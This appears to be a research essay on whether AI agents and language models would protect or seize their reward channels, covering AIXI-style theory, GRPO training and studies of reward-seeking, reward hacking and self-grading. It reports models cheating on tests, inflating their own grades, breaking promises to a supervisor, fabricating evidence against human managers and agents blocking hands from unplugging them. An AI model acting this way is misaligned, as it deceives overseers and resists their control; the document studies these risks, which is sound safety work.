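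A designer can break the tie by adding an explicit death state with its own reward. If that reward is −1 per step, ignoring the hand is worth 0.99 × 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, so the agent has a reason to block the hand. A loose cable can also produce a tie if the software records a 0 when no signal arrives and 0 is the highest reward.

Martin and colleagues suggest using the reward scale as a safety measure. If rewards were negative, an agent would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, and before it became too dangerous to control. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

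All of this depends on treating missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the two are the same. They propose treating missing probability as ignorance instead, because the hypothesis has stopped making predictions and anything might happen next. A cautious agent could then assume the worst possible rewards from that point on. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst is 0 forever, so nothing changes. If they range from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, so the agent would protect itself after all.

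One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples shows that this can also make an agent bolder. A safe action earns 1 per step. A risky action earns 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. If ending means death, with no further reward, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. But an agent that assumes the worst possible rewards after the interaction ends still expects 1 per step, because no reward in this world is lower. It therefore values the risky policy at 4/3 and prefers it.

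Another option is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the agent does this to the hypothesis about the hand, the intact cable gets a probability of 1, and ignoring the hand is worth 100. This removes the danger from the agent's calculations before the agent has any experience.

### What the prior has to contain

Bayes' rule only rescales beliefs the agent already holds. If the prior gives zero probability to a world in which people can unplug the cable, the agent will still give it zero probability after any number of safe steps. The uniform prior instead gives zero probability to a hazard of exactly 0, so the agent can never conclude that its channel is perfectly safe, and the value of protection never reaches zero.

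AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable environment, so it has neither gap, but the size of the weights can still cause trouble. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" that strongly favours a world where any departure from a chosen policy brings a reward of 0 forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against that world, so its belief in it never weakens. The agent departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from continuing.

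The chosen policy could be to block every hand, in which case the agent would guard its cable indefinitely, or it could equally be to sit still. Suppose the agent is 91% sure that any movement will end all its future reward. Blocking a hand is then worth at most about 9, while sitting still is worth 50.5, so the agent lets the hand reach the cable.

More exploration can correct this dogmatism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how strongly it believes each one, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would sometimes act as if hands were harmless, and might lose its reward channel as a result.

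### From AIXI to agents that could exist

No computer can run AIXI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes even algorithms that approximate it as still impractical. Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave differently. Their theorem that the estimated risk goes to zero depends on AIXI's particular prior. But the probability of the risky world falls relative to that of the safe one by Bayes' rule alone, so this result and the cliff example apply to any Bayesian agent that considers both worlds.

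AIXI is separate from the world it acts on and exchanges only actions and observations with it, whereas a real agent runs on a computer that people can reach. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove that AIXI fails as a model of such embedded agents in several of the ways critics have alleged. An agent like AIXI might correctly predict what happens to a cable but have no hypothesis in which switching off the computer it runs on stops it from thinking. It could at most learn that its observations might end.

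Training a neural network planner on other things can overwrite its estimate of the danger. A Bayesian agent would keep exactly the same estimate even after blocking a million threats to its reward channel, because its beliefs change only with evidence, and blocked threats provide none about the danger.

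## What language models know about failures they have never experienced

A Bayesian agent guards its reward channel only if its prior includes worlds in which the channel can fail. A language model can get such a prior from text. Before it receives any reward, it learns to predict large amounts of writing, including accounts of power cuts, unplugged machines, retrained AI systems and agents that tamper with their own reward. A model that has never lost reward may therefore be able to explain how that could happen.

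Explaining a loss is different from acting to prevent it. The model might describe a failing cable accurately and leave it alone, like a planner whose reward predictor outputs 1 for a dead channel. If it did protect the cable, it might be imitating machines in fiction, which usually do so, rather than acting from a protective motivation.

### Training without a critic

Many language models don't have a critic that could value a threat. Developers first train them on text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use one. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to get strong reasoning from its R1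 model, though interest in critics has recently revived. In more than 1,200 training runs, they found that PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few attempts. GRPO often caught up with more attempts per update, but it needed larger batches for longer tasks.

GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

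A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. When the reward is pinned, all four earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy.

Pinned reward therefore does less damage here than it does to a critic, whose low prediction for a hand on the cable soon rises once the agent blocks hands. GRPO stores no such prediction, so whatever tendencies the model had at the seizure mostly stay in place. (Some developers add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. With every advantage at zero, that penalty could slowly undo what reinforcement learning had taught.)

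GRPO can also learn quickly from a failure if the model gets several attempts from the same starting point. Suppose the model blocks a hand in three attempts, earning 1 each time, and ignores it in the fourth, earning 0. The fourth attempt's advantage is −1.73. It would also be −1.73 if that attempt had earned 0.999, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the loss. The model would learn as strongly from a flicker in the reward channel as from a complete outage. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, gives advantages of −0.75 for the outage and −0.00075 for the flicker.

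GRPO's group average is a rough estimate of the starting state's value, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. But the average is computed only during training, and there is no separate average for later states, such as the moment when someone reaches for the cable. Even a model trained with PPO doesn't use its critic to choose actions. If a language model predicts a loss from ignoring a threat, the prediction has to come from the policy network, perhaps in the reasoning it writes before it acts.

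### How a policy could learn to plan for reward

Turner argues that model-free training won't make reward an agent's main goal. Others have pointed out in reply that the behaviour this training strengthens can itself be planning.

A network can be trained to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If it has no memory and the left lever is always the rewarded one during training, it learns to pull left. When the rewarded lever changes, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. If the network instead has a record of its recent pulls and rewards, and the rewarded lever changes often during training, the same training method teaches it to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, with no further change to its weights.

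Such a network behaves as if it were doing Bayesian reasoning. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row make a swap about as likely as not. The trained network represents levers and swaps even though nothing in the training method does.

This network still has to fail before it adapts, and after a seizure the agent sees no failures. But if a sign reliably shows during training which lever gives reward, the network can learn to read the sign and switch levers without failing first. Language models encounter many such signs in training, such as instructions that explain the scoring or files that contain the tests. They could learn a general strategy of finding out what is rewarded and doing it.

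To protect a reward channel, the model would have to extend that strategy to finding out what could stop the reward. Ordinary training gives it little practice at this, because its actions seldom affect whether the scoring works. Training also doesn't have to produce a planner. If the left lever always gives the reward, a habit of pulling it gets as much reward as planning does and takes less computation.

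A learned planner may also plan only a short way ahead. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. Such a model would have reason to deal only with threats that could take effect before the episode ends.

### Acting on a grader known only from documents

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models act on written information about reward. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. These usually coincide, so the researchers gave models false beliefs under which the two differed.

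The experiment used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. There were about 4,600 documents for each claim. One copy of a model might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and a second copy would learn the reverse. If each copy then uses the quotation marks it learned the grader prefers, its belief about the grader has changed its behavior.

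The reversal was necessary because in early trials that taught only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership endorsed it. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no example to copy.

The researchers applied this method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, covering three questions of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to side with the grader rose from the early snapshots to the late ones. Preferences changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader.

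They also compared the earliest and latest snapshots on a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. These are the shares of trials in which they broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
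|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Breaking the promise also completes the task, so the 87% alone could reflect only a strong drive to finish. But both copies faced the same task, so that drive would not explain the difference between them. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite difference. The coding-style results are even clearer, because the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether a program works.

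The late snapshot acted on a reward rule that the researchers had made up. It had only read about the rule, and no reward had ever confirmed it. Text alone changed what the model expected to earn reward, so the model has something like the reward predictor that a planning agent needs. The study measured whether the model sought reward, not whether it defended the source of reward. The documents described what the grader rewards, and the grader was not about to fail in any of the tests.

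Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. After seizing the reward channel, a model that wanted reward for its own sake would have a reason to guard the channel. A model that had only wanted to avoid modification might guard its weights and not care whether reward kept arriving.

The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The models didn't always recall the documents while they worked, even when they could answer direct questions about them. A language model that knew its reward could fail might likewise not recall this when a threat appeared.

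### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Models that learn to exploit their graders sometimes begin to misbehave elsewhere, so self-protection could appear as a side effect. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported this kind of spread in misbehavior in November 2025. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the company told models about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained them in its own coding environments, where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat and also misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming, in some cases by undermining human oversight.

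Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models. For comparison, they gave some models the same training with the cheats disabled. In the four runs where models learned to cheat using knowledge from documents alone, the models gave misaligned responses 6% to 13% of the time on average. Most of the increase came from one test, in which a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI trading program if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules. The assistant can fabricate the evidence, and the four models did so in 15% to 65% of trials. The increase was less clear for the smaller of the two openly available models, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned.

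The trading test measures attempts to gain more influence, not defence of something the model already has, and reward was never at stake in it.

In the replication, the document training taught the models about the cheats but mostly did not make them more inclined to use them, unless the prompt gave mild encouragement. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models began to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also mentioned the cheats, all four models learned to use them. A model that has read about reward channels failing may similarly need some experience in which that knowledge is useful before it acts on it.

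Other studies disagree about how far the misconduct spreads. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), researchers trained models on simple conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant cheats. The models then cheated in new and more realistic tasks, and some also misbehaved in other ways. The models learned from examples, not reward, so the study measured how imitation generalizes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 0% on its main misalignment test after training to cheat, although they did worse than before on most of three other tests.

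In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b using only reinforcement learning, without telling them anything about the cheats. Both models discovered many cheats, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. After training, they also cheated more on unfamiliar programming tasks. But their misalignment scores stayed near zero on Anthropic's six tests, except on one that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

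Yudelson and Ivanov's models also put little effort into unfamiliar situations. In one maze task, a file contained the reward function. The models rarely looked at the file, but when they did, they exploited the reward function successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. A model like this might seize a badly protected reward channel and then fail to check whether anything threatened it.

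### Beliefs that don't survive further training

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about cheating may lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious character. If so, some of the model's wider misconduct comes from what it has read about cheaters.

Experiments that change the meaning of cheating support this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. When the prompt during training described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that never had. (Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts.)

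Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents explaining that cheating helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended that view in debate. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. When documents instead linked cheating with particular ethical positions, models that learned to cheat did adopt those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can add a new association but does not easily replace an old one.

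Language models' training data includes many texts about machines that don't want to be switched off. If the result holds more widely, a model later trained on documents saying that an interrupted reward channel is harmless might give answers that match those documents but still act on the association it learned from the earlier texts. The model's answers to questions about its reward channel are therefore weak evidence of what it would do.

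### Models that grade themselves

Among these experiments, David Africa and Hans Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* comes closest to showing a model seize its reward channel. They trained two small language models under three arrangements. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the third, the grade the model gave itself was its reward.

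The models quickly learned to give themselves high grades when those grades set their reward. On a summarization task, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 under outside grading. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The outcome also depended on the task and the model. On arithmetic, Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still got 75% of its answers right.

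This training method had no critic either. It compared each reward with a running average of earlier rewards. Once the model was earning nearly 1 every time, the average approached 1 too, and there was almost nothing left to learn. If someone had then overridden a grade with 0, the model would have received a strong negative signal at once.

Africa and Ting never did this, so their experiment measured reward seeking and not reward defence. They also prove that manipulating the reward beats working on the task, but the proof assumes that the manipulation is available in every state, so nobody can take it away and the agent has nothing to protect.

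### The missing experiment

A search of recent preprints found no experiment that pins an agent's reward and then introduces a threat to it. The closest work from 2026 involves small agents in grid worlds. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three needs that grow over time, and rewarded them separately for relieving those needs and for the task of fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Some agents could also take an action that reset all their needs at once. These agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the reset.

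The agents with the reset kept choosing almost at random and didn't learn to press it efficiently. The reset made up between 6% and 27% of their choices. They collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward available from relief, but less than half of what they could have collected by also solving the task. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, all 20 agents solved the task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) found a similar drop with a different reward, from 20 of 20 runs solved to 4 of 20.

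These results fit the expectation that an agent with easy access to satisfaction goes idle. They don't show whether it would defend the source of that satisfaction, because the reset always worked and nothing threatened it. The networks were also small and had not been trained on text.

The existing methods could be combined into a direct test. A model that grades itself could train until its reward stays near the maximum. One copy would then read documents saying that reward falls to zero when the scoring program stops, and another would read that the last reward repeats. Each copy would then face a threat it could avert without giving anything up, such as a disk that is about to fill up and stop the program. If only the first copy clears the disk, its belief about reward is the likely reason. If both clear it, the cause is more likely habit or tidiness. A full disk is a better threat to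 use than an engineer about to unplug the machine, because there are far fewer stories about it for a model to imitate.
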